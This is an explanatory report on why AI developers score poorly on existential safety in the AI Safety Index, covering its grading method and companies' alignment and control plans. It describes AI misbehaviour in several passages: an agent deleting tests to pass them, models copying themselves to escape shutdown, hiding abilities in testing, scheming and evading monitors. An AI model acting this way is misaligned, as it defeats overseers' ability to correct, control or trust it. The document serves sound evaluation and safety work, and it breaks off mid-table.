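# Why every AI developer is graded poorly on planning for existential safety

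## Who grades AI developers, and what existential safety means

Since 2024, a few outside groups have graded the companies that build the most capable AI systems on how they handle safety. The grades cover matters such as how a company tests its models before release, what it tells the public, and what it plans to do about AI more capable than people.

In July 2026 an expert panel graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). On a scale where the top grade is worth 4.3, overall scores ranged from 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 (a fail) for the French company Mistral. All nine companies did poorly on existential safety, the part of the index that deals with AI at or beyond human level. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) got an F. The index's written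 summary gives the highest existential safety grade as C-, but the highest in its table is D+.

The same judges saw large differences in the companies' overall safety practices but found none of them close to ready for the systems that several are trying to build. Any explanation of the low marks for existential safety planning has to be consistent with the wide spread in overall marks.

### Superhuman AI, alignment and control

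Superhuman AI means a system that outperforms people across most kinds of intellectual work. A system would qualify if it could design better AI than any research team and also run a company or plan a military campaign. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The existential safety grade covers future systems that could match human abilities, as well as those that could exceed them.

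Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to repair some software until it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent has met the instruction as worded without doing what the programmer wanted. In a coding tool this is a nuisance that somebody soon notices, but the same failure is a larger worry in a system that its developers cannot outthink.

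Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the AI evaluation group METR, describes one version in which a model copies itself across servers, manages its own deployment and earns the money to keep running. Switching off the developer's copy would then do very little to stop it.

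The raters use "existential safety" to mean preparedness for extreme risks of this kind from future AI. This is an odd thing to grade, because they have to judge strategies and research programmes aimed at systems that do not exist yet, and no company has a track record of controlling such systems. For the index's section on current harms, they can draw on benchmark results, lawsuits and reported incidents.

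*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that AI developers can become safer by studying their accidents, as aviation and nuclear power largely did. Some of the harms could be global or irreversible, leaving no second attempt. Models may gain abilities faster than developers can build safeguards for them. An advanced model might also hide its abilities during testing or work around its restrictions, which would make the tests unreliable. If this reasoning holds, developers need a plan before they build the system, and an outsider can fairly ask to see it. The Future of Life Institute adds that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, which is part of its case for grading the subject separately.

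### Safety frameworks, thresholds and tolerances

Much of the evidence comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model crosses it when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that has reached this level until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk.

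What counts as "sufficiently" depends on a company's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, a company might accept less than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to an event killing a thousand people or more. The company acts when a threshold is reached, and the tolerance is how much risk may remain afterward. If a company never writes its tolerance down, Stelling and colleagues point out, the tolerance is implicit in its choice of safeguards, where outsiders have trouble examining it. A written figure also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standard.

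METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first company version appeared that September. The practice spread through a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), voluntary pledges that sixteen companies had accepted. Each agreed to publish a protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks and managing any it found. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published a framework, including the early adopters. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index have one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

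Laws have since begun to cover what developers had pledged. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear. Most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

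A company can have a safety framework without having a plan for superhuman AI. In METR's comparison of the twelve policies in place at the end of 2025, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, where the danger is a person misusing the model. Only three, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, named misalignment or loss of control as a category. Five others listed related concerns, such as AI that automates AI research or replicates itself, so the gap is narrower than those counts suggest. Meta has since written provisions on loss of control. Still, the typical framework developed around misuse, and a company can do respectable work on misuse while having little to offer on control.

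### The three raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Its index is the broadest of the three ratings. The 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains, including indicators on whistleblower policies and military contracts. FLI's staff gather the evidence from public documents and a company survey. Letter grades then come from seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The first edition came out in November 2024, and two more followed in 2025. The latest came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. FLI openly says the index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies whose commercial incentives may conflict with safety.

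The institute that publishes the index is not neutral on the underlying question either. When the latest edition appeared, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the index's 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute's position is still relevant context, although this indicator belongs to the information-sharing domain and does not affect the existential safety grade, and the panel assigns the grades rather than the institute.

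SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates only what companies have written in their safety frameworks and gives the result as a percentage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the practice and 100% if its treatment is exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues give the fullest account of the method. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%.

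Those figures measure written commitments, so a careful company with a thin document will score badly, and a company could score well with a document that its engineers ignore. SaferAI has rated companies since at least October 2024, when TIME covered an earlier round in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). The organisation used to mark out of five, and *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, the post that introduced that system, reported that every company was still far from the "strong" band above four. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

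Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, launched AI Lab Watch alone, without an organisation or funding. It scored what leading developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks, in both practice and policy, and linked each score to the supporting material. Stein-Perlman rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and described the site as mostly a collection of information. When a reader objected to the percentages, Stein-Perlman replied that they were still much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, which is a fair question about any of these ratings. The scorecard was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover anything companies did in 2026, including rewriting several frameworks.

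The three assessments overlap because FLI draws on the other two. Its grades on safety frameworks use SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI collected. Its grades on existential safety use AI Lab Watch's record of which companies published which safety research, extended to cover later work and more companies. FLI's own panel assigns the grades.

### Absolute grades and relative rankings

Suppose nine students sit an exam with a pass mark of 50. The best student scores 40, the next two score 38 and 30, and the other six score less than 15. A relative ranking, which compares the students with each other, puts the student with 40 first, but all nine fail on absolute grades, which compare each score with a fixed standard. If the teacher graded on a curve, the best student would get an A, and nobody could tell from the report card that the exam had gone badly.

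FLI asks its reviewers for absolute grades, using scales based on fixed standards of performance, with no allowance for a company's size or home country. If FLI graded on a curve, Anthropic and OpenAI would have an A in existential safety, because no company did better. SaferAI's percentages are also absolute. Anthropic's 34% is its share of the available marks and doesn't depend on how other companies score.

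News reports tend to conflate a company's rank with its grade. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Those are changes in rank, and Meta placed fourth with an overall score of 1.32, a D+, and an F for existential safety. A company can also rise in a ranking without changing anything if the firms above it get worse.

One difficulty with absolute marks is that somebody must decide what full marks require. SaferAI took its standard from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, and Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a field this young. FLI leaves much of the decision to each panellist's judgement. Failing grades are a serious criticism if the standard asks for steps that a willing developer could take this year, but if it requires something that no company can do at present,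 they describe the state of the science more than the companies.

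## How the existential safety grade is produced

FLI gives its reviewers a written scale and a file of evidence on each company. The reviewers largely decide for themselves how to interpret both, so the grade for existential safety is more like an examiner's mark for an essay than a benchmark score.

### From evidence to a letter

For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff at the Future of Life Institute reviewed research papers, policy documents, interviews, legislative testimony, press coverage and the technical reports that companies release with their models, up to the cut-off of 3 June. They preferred a company's own documents to accounts by others, but relied on investigative journalism for what companies had not disclosed.

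On 20 April they also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered in every earlier edition. The survey is of limited help in assessing existential safety. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, and only about a dozen, on the internal use of models and on safety practices and teams, are closely related to existential safety. The first edition's survey had 85 questions in seven categories, one of which was existential safety (Future of Life Institute, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, 2024).

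FLI cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also concedes that a company with a poor strategy is hard to distinguish from one that discloses little. Z.ai, for example, told FLI that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk, and it got an F. Outsiders cannot grade a plan they have not seen, though the F may be harsh.

The staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets, one set for each domain. The sheets define the indicators, explain why they matter and list what FLI found for each company. They also summarise the relevant Chinese rules, so that reviewers do not judge Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek by expectations formed in the United States and Europe. FLI found no binding Chinese law or technical standard that applies to existential safety, though Chinese leaders have made speeches about keeping AI under human control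 and a non-binding governance framework has the same aim.

The seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Each grades only the domains that suit their expertise, and the methods section does not give the number of reviewers per domain. At least four people graded each domain in 2024, and at least three did in Winter 2025. A reviewer gives a company one letter for the whole domain and does not mark the indicators separately. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may care mostly about whether a company has a plan, while another gives more credit for published research. Reviewers can add short justifications, which the Future of Life Institute quotes without names. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

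FLI then turns each letter into a number on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is zero. A plus or minus moves the value by 0.3, so a D+ counts as 1.3 and a D- as 0.7. FLI averages the reviewers' numbers to get the company's score for the domain, and averages the six domain scores to get its overall score.

### The four indicators

Existential Safety Strategy is the most demanding of the domain's four indicators. It covers a company's published plans for managing catastrophic risk from AI at or beyond human level. Many of the companies expect to build such systems within two to five years, so FLI wants a detailed research agenda that is highly likely to solve the core problems of alignment and control very soon. The company should also be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and reliably stop it from escaping. It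 needs a protocol for serious warning signs, clear criteria for halting development, and a roadmap for cyber defences that could hold off terrorist groups and well-resourced states.

The rest of the description is about politics. A company should explain how it would govern a superintelligence, or let society do so, and how it would keep its insiders from using one to seize power. It should also say how people will share the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment. Documents that mainly make recommendations to governments do not count. FLI's staff separately look for a quantitative safety plan, one with numerical bounds on the risk that alignment or control fails. They found none at any of the nine companies.

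Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions covers models used inside the company that built them. Internal use is usually the first time a very capable model acts in the real world for long periods. FLI's main concern is scheming, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing other goals, and might sabotage safety research or evade oversight. A company earns credit for concrete plans tied to capability thresholds, published methods of testing its controls, and a procedure for investigating a model that may be scheming. A general statement that it monitors its models is not enough, and research on monitoring counts only if the company says whether and how it will use the results.

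For Technical AI Safety Research, FLI counts publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm. It excludes research on capabilities and hallucination (models stating falsehoods), as well as model cards (the technical summaries that accompany a release). Reviewers see a total for each year and a link to the full list, so they have to read the papers to judge their quality.

Supporting External Safety Research covers mentoring, grants and unusually deep model access for outside researchers. Companies that publish their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) get some recognition because anyone can then study the model. Two reviewers questioned this in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), arguing that releasing the weights of the most capable systems might do more harm than good.

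Half of the indicators are about research, and a company could do well on both without any plan for superhuman AI. Something like this seems to have happened in Summer 2026. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the three companies' lead over the other six to their research and support for outside researchers. If the grade covered only planning, the companies with a D+ would presumably be closer to those with an F.

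### What a company must do for each grade

The grading sheet describes five levels, which come to this in paraphrase:

| Grade | What the company has |
|---|---|
| A | A complete strategy supported by evidence, including numerical safeguards and a research plan for keeping systems aligned and under control |
| B | A strong strategy with clear aims for alignment and a technical route that will probably prevent catastrophe |
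| C | A basic strategy, with some general preparation and research but few technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | A weak strategy, with vague or partial plans for alignment and control and little sign of technical rigour |
| F | No credible strategy, and either no safeguards or conduct that adds to catastrophic risk |

A C in existential safety depends on what a company has prepared, while a B also requires technical pathways that are "likely to prevent catastrophic risks". On FLI's scale for safety frameworks, a B requires a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight and only minor gaps, which a company can achieve by writing a better policy. A better-written plan will not earn a B in existential safety unless the reviewer also believes that the methods will succeed.

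The Future of Life Institute says that alignment, control, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness are unresolved, and that systems are growing more complex every year. If that is right, it's hard to see how a company building superhuman AI could earn even a B today on a literal reading of the scale.

A good grade is still possible. "Likely" is weaker than "certain", so a reviewer could accept a promising approach before anyone has completed it. FLI also offers the scale as an aid to consistency, so reviewers may interpret it generously. They don't seem to have done so. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

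A company could also prevent the catastrophe by declining to build the system. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged companies to present a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI or make clear that they do not intend to pursue it. Renouncing superhuman AI, or promising to wait until somebody has solved alignment, requires no scientific breakthrough. But the grading scale has no obvious place for a company that does this, because its description of a B covers only alignment objectives and technical pathways. A strict reviewer might, oddly, give such a company a mediocre grade for doing too little alignment research.

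An A also requires quantitative safeguards. Nobody can yet prove that the chance of losing control of some future system is below one in a million, but a company could do part of the work now by publishing its best estimate, with reasons, and letting others criticize it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted in Winter 2025 that no company had published such an estimate. A reviewer for FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) wanted more than an estimate, saying that companies should show that the risks "are actually below an acceptable threshold" and that none had a plan for doing so. An honest estimate could easily fail this test, because the risk it reports might be alarmingly high.

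A C requires a basic strategy, with general preparation and some research. The safeguards can be few and hard to measure, and the company does not need to solve alignment or provide a probability. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked every company to publish "a first concrete plan, however imperfect", which sounds like C-level work. No company has had a C in any of the four editions. The state of the science can explain why no company has an A or a B, but not why the best grade is a D+.

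### Rounding, and what an F can hide

FLI rounds its averages down to the next letter grade. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 appears as a C+ because a B- requires 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 appears as an F because a D- requires 0.7. All the numerical scores in the Winter 2025 edition fit this rule.

Rounding down makes the letter grades look somewhat harsher than the underlying scores. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine overall grades for Summer 2026 would rise. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with a failing grade overall. Rounding down can also turn a small change in score into a change of letter grade. OpenAI's overall score slipped from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, and its grade fell from C+ to C.

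The effect is greatest at the bottom, because there is no grade between an F at zero and a D- at 0.7. Five companies got an F for existential safety in Winter 2025, and the Future of Life Institute gives their averages as 0.40 for xAI, 0.33 for both Z.ai and Meta, and zero for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Three reviewers' grades would average 0.33 if one gave a D and the other two gave an F. Of the five companies, only DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got an F from every reviewer.

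For Summer 2026, FLI published the domain letters without decimals. Reviewers approved of Meta starting to engage with frontier risks, but its F could stand for 0.6 or 0.1, so the letter doesn't show whether this raised its score. The letters also don't show how much reviewers disagreed. A D+ could come from three reviewers who each gave a D+, or from three who gave a C, a D+ and a D.

### The effect on overall grades

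Because every domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, anyone can work out roughly how a company would do without existential safety. Anthropic's overall score in Summer 2026 was 2.66, so its six domain scores add up to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety means a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. Taking that away and dividing by five gives the average of the other domains:

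- with existential safety at 1.3, (15.96 − 1.3) ÷ 5 = 2.93
- with existential safety at 1.7, (15.96 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 2.85

Either way, Anthropic's grade would rise from C+ to B-. Under the same calculation, OpenAI's grade would rise one step and Google DeepMind's would not change.

| Company | Overall score | Existential safety score | Average of the other five domains | Overall grade | Grade without the domain |
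|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 2.85 to 2.93 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 2.40 to 2.48 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 2.15 to 2.21 | C | C |

The Future of Life Institute published decimal scores for Winter 2025, so the effect of the existential safety score on the overall score can be calculated exactly. Anthropic's six domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67, the same as its published overall score. Without the 1.22 for existential safety, the average is 2.96. The same change would have raised OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.57 and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.26, and neither company's letter grade would have changed.

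The existential safety domain lowers the leading companies' overall scores by about 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. That can change the letter grade of a company near a boundary, but the leaders' overall grades would be unimpressive even without this domain. The overall grade is also a poor guide to reviewers' views of a company's readiness for superhuman AI, since a company with an A in the other five domains and zero in this one would average 3.33 and receive a B+.

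### Four editions of the same grade

The index has graded existential safety four times. The table gives the averages in brackets for the two 2025 editions.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D (1.00) | D (1.22) | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F (0.67) | D (1.00) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- (0.77) | D (1.15) | D |
| Meta | F | F (0.33) | F (0.33) | F |
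| xAI | F | F (0.23) | F (0.40) | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in the first two editions) | F | F (0.00) | F (0.33) | F |
| DeepSeek | not included | F (0.00) | F (0.00) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not included | not included | F (0.00) | F |
| Mistral | not included | not included | not included | F |

The best grade has always been a D or a D+, and Anthropic's grade has returned to its 2024 level. The three companies that FLI added later have received only Fs, so a field-wide average would be a misleading measure of progress.

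Comparisons with 2024 are also shaky because the indicators and graders have changed. The domain was then called Existential Safety Strategy, and one of its four indicators concerned companies' capability goals. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replaced that indicator with the one on internal monitoring and control, and it has kept the same four since. The panel has changed each time, from seven reviewers in 2024 to six, then eight, then seven. In 2024, FLI also chose a subset of the panel to grade this domain.

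For Summer 2026, the table uses the D+ from FLI's scorecard as the best grade in this domain. FLI's written summary and its two-page version say that no company exceeds a C-, which is strictly true if the best grade is a D+ but would be an odd way to report it. The D+ is the safer reading because the scorecard and the separate table for the domain agree on it. The prose contains at least one other slip of this kind, giving OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C+ where the scorecard has a C. The discrepancy matters little because even if Anthropic's true grade were a C-, its other five domains would average at least 2.79, which is still a B-.

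Anthropic and OpenAI both went from a D in Winter 2025 to a D+ in Summer 2026. For Anthropic, this could mean almost nothing. Its average needed to rise from 1.22 to 1.30, and it would already have had a D+ in Winter 2025 if averages were rounded to the nearest grade. If three people grade the domain, one reviewer moving from a D to a D+ adds 0.10 to the average. The number of graders may well be that small, because three or six reviewers would produce averages like all those in Summer 2025. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined between the two latest editions. The Summer 2026 sheet includes a reminder, absent from the previous one, that reviewers may use pluses and minuses. The scale describes only whole letters, so each reviewer decides what separates a D from a D+.

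OpenAI's rise is harder to dismiss. Its average went from 0.67 in Summer 2025 to 1.00 in Winter 2025 and at least 1.30 in Summer 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had found no public plan at OpenAI for controlling models in internal use in Winter 2025, but it had found one by Summer 2026. The improvement is probably real, though it concerns monitoring. On strategy, FLI still found nothing explicit from OpenAI on how it would ensure alignment or control.

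Google DeepMind's grade stayed at D, but its average, previously 1.15, could now be anywhere from 1.0 to just under 1.3. The standard may also shift somewhat. The A to F descriptions are identical in the two latest editions, but FLI also holds that a company's strategy should be more sophisticated the more ambitious its goals are and the sooner it expects to achieve them. A reviewer who follows that advice could fairly give the same plan a lower grade in 2026 than in 2024.

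## What companies have published about controlling superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute's strategy indicator is in effect the Institute's request for a technical plan for alignment and control, a plan for the transition to human-level AI, and a plan for governing superhuman systems afterwards.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published a good deal about the technical problem, less about the transition and very little about governance. Most of their documents are research agendas and statements of principle rather than the explicit strategy that the Future of Life Institute looked for. These documents describe what a company is working on, whereas a strategy would also cover what it will do if the research fails or takes too long. Stuart Russell, one of the panellists, made the same complaint in the press release for the previous edition, *AI company safety practices fall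 short of public commitments*. Chief executives claim to know how to build superhuman AI, he wrote, yet "none can show how they'll prevent us from losing control".

FLI's staff also note whether a company's leadership has declared a document to be the company's strategy or members of a safety team have only proposed it. A company has no obligation to follow its researchers' proposals, however good they are.

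### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long technical report on severe, civilisation-scale harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team defines AGI as a system at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the report identifies four kinds of risk: people may misuse the system, the system may be misaligned, it may cause harm by mistake, or harm may come from the way companies, governments and AI systems interact. The team concentrates on misuse and misalignment, where it thinks technical work can help most directly.

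The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to make the model behave well, then put security measures around it to limit the damage if that fails. For example, if an AI agent maintains a company's servers, good training should make it unlikely to copy itself to an outside machine, and access controls and monitoring should stop it if it tries.

Developers would decide whether these defences are good enough by writing a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe to deploy. The team describes two types. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to do serious harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model may have those skills but argues that the safeguards would catch it if it misbehaved.

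Inability cases become harder to make as models improve, and would be nearly impossible to make for a superhuman system. The developer would have to rely on a control case, showing that people can reliably catch misbehavior by a system more capable than they are. The plan is therefore most convincing for AI near human level, which is roughly how the team defines AGI.

Google DeepMind has since extended its formal policy in the same direction. The April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework treats two kinds of ability as misalignment risks: a model's ability to do AI research, and its combination of stealth (evading oversight) and situational awareness (recognising its own circumstances, such as being in a test). The company set a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, as an early warning.

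Google DeepMind's governance plan is largely missing. Its safety team reasonably left structural risks out of its technical report, but FLI lists no other Google DeepMind document on who would govern a superhuman system or how people would share the benefits. The transition plan is also thin, since the latest framework no longer includes the earlier language about pausing development.

### Anthropic's overlapping safeguards

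Anthropic starts from the view that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), it described an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic future, depending on how hard the problem turns out to be. It also set out six areas of research, including interpretability, testing for dangerous failures, and scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check themselves. Some of this research could help in more than one of the three futures.

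Two people at the company published narrower plans in 2025. In "The Urgency of Interpretability", chief executive Dario Amodei described a race between understanding models and making them more intelligent. He aimed to have tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems". In "Putting up Bumpers", researcher Sam Bowman proposed treating alignment as an engineering problem, with continuous testing and several overlapping safety mechanisms. This approach relies on noticing mistakes in time to correct them, rather than on getting alignment right at the first attempt.

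Anthropic also addresses loss of control in a formal policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it updated in March 2026. The framework covers models that develop and autonomously pursue goals that conflict with their developers' intentions or their users' interests. It sorts models into two tiers by how autonomous and deceptive they are and how far they could act without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, both tiers are qualitative.

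Anthropic's risk reports on the dangers of its models could make the technical argument easier to challenge. Under the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must bring in at least one outside reviewer if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has redacted information that an outside researcher would consider important. The reviewer examines the evidence and reasoning and records any disagreements. This can expose a weak argument, but it can't provide a method of control if the company lacks one.

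FLI found no account of how Anthropic would ensure that a superhuman system stays under control. Anthropic does list some of the governance safeguards that FLI asks for, including rules that would bind all employees, even the chief executive, and restrictions on unauthorised changes to models. Both could make it harder for insiders to seize power with the company's AI. But Anthropic only recommends these safeguards for the whole industry and doesn't promise to adopt them.

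### OpenAI's step-by-step approach

OpenAI has the broadest statement of the three. *How we think about safety and alignment* covers misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption. The company used to expect a single moment when AI would suddenly become transformative. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI just one of them, and this change is the basis of its plan. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

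OpenAI combines this with layers of defence, and with safety methods that should improve as models become more capable. For example, it has shown that criticism written by AI helps people notice flaws in a model's answers, and more capable models should write better criticism. OpenAI believes people can use AI this way to align superintelligence, but adds that "it's not yet proven".

OpenAI's transition plan is mostly a list of options. If a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company may test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has built rather than the AI itself. OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for when to take these steps. It also says that society should set broad limits on AI's behaviour and that people must be able to intervene and switch systems off. It does not explain how society would set those limits, or what would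 stop OpenAI's leaders from ignoring them.

An episode in July 2026 tested iterative deployment on a small scale. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The approach worked more or less as intended, because a limited release exposed a problem before a wide release. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but argued that if they only patch each new symptom, they are "sitting on a time bomb". Outsiders can't easily tell which of these OpenAI did, because a model would pass the new tests either way.

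OpenAI published more specific plans that summer, but FLI had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's D+ does not reflect them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards that should reinforce one another: alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security measures limit what a model can reach. The company said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold while it gathered that evidence from smaller ones. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, also includes risk tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

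In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why the technical problem remains open. Developers train models to behave well in a limited range of situations and then use them in very different ones, where the training may not carry over. Pachocki describes two main methods of alignment training. Developers can reward good behaviour while a model learns to complete tasks, but the success of this method depends on how many situations the training covers. Or they can shape a model's character through the text it learns from, but later training on very hard objectives can weaken that character until the model's well-meaning reasoning is distorted to justify whatever achieves the goal.

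Together, these documents are closer to a plan than the older page of principles. They cover what OpenAI does during training, what it watches for and when staff should intervene. They still don't explain how the company would know that its methods will work on a system smarter than its researchers.

### The other six companies

Meta has changed its approach the most. Its April 2026 framework added loss of control as a risk category, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. Meta also listed wider risks, such as AI gathering resources or copying itself, and people depending on AI so heavily that they lose the skills to oversee it, but it made no binding commitment to assess or reduce them. It promises to publish a description of how each of its most advanced systems should behave, including that the system should accept being shut down, and to report how well the system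 complies. The Future of Life Institute considers this the start of engagement with the subject but still finds no strategy.

xAI's early work seems to have stalled. The company published a draft risk policy in February 2025 and a fuller one that August, with numerical thresholds for a few risks. FLI found no progress after that and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Z.ai has not published its internal strategy. It told FLI that the field is developing rapidly and many solutions are still uncertain, but it endorses the principles that models should reason in ways people can follow and that developers should avoid training that encourages models to disguise their reasoning. FLI found no public strategy from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Mistral may not have published one because it disagrees about the danger; FLI says its leaders consistently play down extreme risks. A company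 that doubts the risk has little reason to plan for it, but explaining its doubts publicly would be more useful to outsiders.

OpenAI has published some relevant numbers since FLI found no quantitative safety plan at any company. *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks. But the comparison doesn't show how large the remaining risk is, and a test on coding tasks gives no upper limit on the chance that a more capable system escapes control.

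### Internal monitoring and safety research

OpenAI has published the most about how it monitors the models it uses internally. An automated system reviews what its coding agents do and alerts staff if an agent seems to be acting against a user's intentions or the company's rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, the system covered all standard internal use of coding agents by June 2026.

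In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run, or every use of a model with tools such as a web browser. For models at least as capable as Sol, it then made monitoring mandatory during all testing with tools and all reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) with tools. For Astra, monitoring applies to all use with tools. Monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to its customers' use of Astra with tools.

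OpenAI also seems to have closed a gap that FLI had criticised. It had told FLI that its staff used the model widely before outside testers finished their work. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, but this is the company's own evaluation and does not replace outside testing.

The other companies' commitments are more conditional:

- Anthropic promises to collect records of all critical AI development work, and to have AI check them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. The promise applies to models that reach its threshold for automating research.
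- Google DeepMind says it will add safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them.
- Meta promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with summaries for the authorities where appropriate.
- Z.ai told FLI that it records internal use and analyses it for abnormal activity, but it has not published a plan.

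FLI found no public plan from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Research is easier to check, because outsiders can read it. FLI counted the companies' safety publications up to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
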